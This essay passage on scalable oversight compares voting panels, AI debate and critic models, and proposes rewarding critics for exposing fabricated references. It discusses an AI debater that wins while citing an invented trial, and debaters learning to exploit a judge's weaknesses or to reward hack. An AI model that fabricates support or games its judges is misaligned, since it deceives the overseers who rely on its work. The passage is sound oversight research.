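The best human results came from the votes of groups whose members never met. Carro and colleagues formed the groups afterwards from judges who had read the same debate. These judges had already gained about 13 points individually from debate, so voting accounts for only part of the groups' 19-point gain. In a separate experiment, judges discussed the question with each other after the debate. Their accuracy stayed at about 62%, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71.

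A vote improves accuracy only if members tend to be right and don't all make the same mistakes. If each of three judges is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability:

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

If three judges decide independently and each is right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right 65% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time, because voting favors the more common answer, which in this case is wrong. If all three always give the same answer, their vote is no more accurate than one judge's answer.

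AI judges often come close to giving the same answer every time. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), errors within panels of a single Qwen3 model had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97. A common formula for the effective size of a panel of *n* judges whose errors have a correlation of *ρ* is:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

At a correlation of 0.95, seven judges are equivalent to about 1.04 independent ones. Panels that mixed model families also did worse than they would have if their judges were independent. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small models as judges, the best three-judge panel was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points better than the best single judge. The leading judges shared most of their mistakes.

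Discussion can make shared errors worse. Carro and colleagues gave AI judges right or wrong beliefs through their instructions and let them confer. In three-judge panels of copies of one model, an outnumbered judge switched to the majority's answer 26% of the time if its belief was right and 18% if it was wrong. In panels of different models, the pattern reversed, with 19% switching from a right belief and 26% from a wrong one, although the reversal was statistically significant only in panels of seven. Discussion also raised the accuracy of the mixed seven-judge panels from 58% to 64%. The mixed panels varied in personas as well as models, so either could explain the benefit.

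When a panel checks references, the voting rule matters as much as who is on the panel. The table applies the checking rates from the earlier example of 100 claims to several reviewers of the same fabricated reference. In that example, a reviewer checks 10% of sources for claims she believes and 80% for claims she doubts.

| Panel | Missed if one objection is enough | Missed if a majority must object |
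|---|---|---|
| One believer | 90% | 90% |
| Three believers who choose sources independently | 73% | 97% |
| Three believers who always open the same sources | 90% | 90% |
| Two believers and one doubter | 16% | 85% |

A majority vote makes sense when everyone has weighed the same evidence. Here, one doubter may be the only reviewer who has looked for the trial, and two colleagues who never looked could outvote her. An organisation should therefore check every specific objection to a source, even if only one reviewer raises it.

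A panel whose members hold different beliefs helps because they are likely to open different sources. Specialists who trained together and read the same journals may open similar sources, even if they review the text separately. A reader with no opinion on the drug could add more than a third cardiologist would.

### Bad support that nobody has a reason to expose

None of these AI oversight experiments had specialists judge claims in their own field. Expertise could make debate more effective, because a specialist can spot a false objection that would fool a lay judge. It could also make debate less effective, because a specialist has stronger beliefs and may dismiss an objection to a familiar claim without checking it.

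Debate over conclusions is also poorly suited to catching fabricated support. Suppose two AI systems debate whether the cardiologist's drug prevents strokes, and the one arguing that it does cites an invented trial. Its opponent has good reason to point this out. But the cardiologist knows the drug works, so she may give the right verdict without looking up the trial. Judges in the experiments also scored a point for the right answer, whatever they thought of the support.

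If developers trained debaters on her verdicts, the debater that invented the trial would still win. Its opponent would get no reward for exposing the fabrication, and training could discourage such objections if they never changed her mind.

A critic that can choose its own position has even less reason to object. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed answers to code and logic problems, and a critic then agreed or disagreed with them. This avoids forcing a model to defend something false. But if an AI text's conclusion that the drug prevents strokes is correct, a critic asked only about that conclusion should agree, even if the cited trial doesn't exist.

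### Rewarding a critic for attacking the support

A critic could instead earn its reward for finding faults in the support, whether or not the conclusion is true. It would have to show each fault with evidence that someone can check, such as a database search that finds no record of the cited trial or a passage showing that the trial measured something else. Two critics could then agree on the conclusion and still compete to find bad references.

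Elasky and colleagues' results suggest when an opposing argument might help. Using five pairs of a stronger and a weaker AI model, they compared a format in which only the proposer argued with one that included a critic. In three pairs, the weaker model judged the proposed answers better with a critic, mainly because it accepted fewer wrong ones. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge checked less when a critic took part. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

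A critic that can search databases and read papers should have an advantage over an expert who sees only the AI text. But that advantage is wasted if the expert treats the critic's objections as one more opinion and doesn't look at the evidence. Elasky and colleagues also found that further rounds of argument after a single critique added almost nothing. When checking references, the expert's time would be better spent opening the sources that the critic flags.

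Training such a critic may be easier than training a good debater. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained models through debates that another AI system judged. The debaters seemed to learn to point out mistakes much more easily than to convince the judge of the true solution. A critic of references needs only the easier skill, because it can show that a source doesn't exist without proving anything about the drug.

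Kenton and colleagues also expect debaters to learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses unless designers restrict them. A critic's reward should therefore depend on whether someone checks the source and confirms the fault. If it depended on whether the expert found the critic convincing, training could teach the critic to make persuasive objections to sound references.

The reward also has to balance missed faults against false alarms. If the critic gains *g* for a confirmed fault and loses *l* for a false alarm, it earns more on average by flagging a reference when the chance of a fault is greater than:

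*l* / (*g* + *l*)

If checking a source takes five minutes and putting right a missed fabrication takes ten hours, as assumed earlier, a reference is worth checking when it has more than a 1 in 120 chance of being fabricated. The critic would follow that rule if its reward for a confirmed fault were 119 times its penalty for a false alarm. If the reward and penalty were equal, it would not flag any reference it rated less than 50% likely to be fabricated.

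Someone also has to define what counts as a fault. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines AI solutions to hard science problems and finds that some reach the right answer without the reasoning the problem was meant to test. For example, a model may find a number by repeatedly halving the range it could lie in, instead of doing the analysis. Every step is correct, so a checker that looks for wrong steps is poorly suited to finding such shortcuts. When one was used to find them, only about 42% of its flags were right. A critic of references could similarly confirm that every detail about a trial is accurate and miss that the trial is irrelevant to the claim.

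The critic also should not be prone to the same errors as the writer. If both models learned from papers that cite the same nonexistent work, or both find an entry for it on Google Scholar, the critic may accept the reference too. A different model with access to different databases would help, though the results for AI panels suggest that changing the model may not be enough.

The experiment proposed earlier for separating agreement from deference could also test this design, using only claims the specialists already believe. One group would review the text without help, a second would also read a debate about each conclusion, and a third would instead get objections from a critic trained to find faults in the support. If ordinary debate is enough, the second group should catch about as many fabrications as the third. If an opponent helps only when it attacks the support, the second group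 should do little better than the first.
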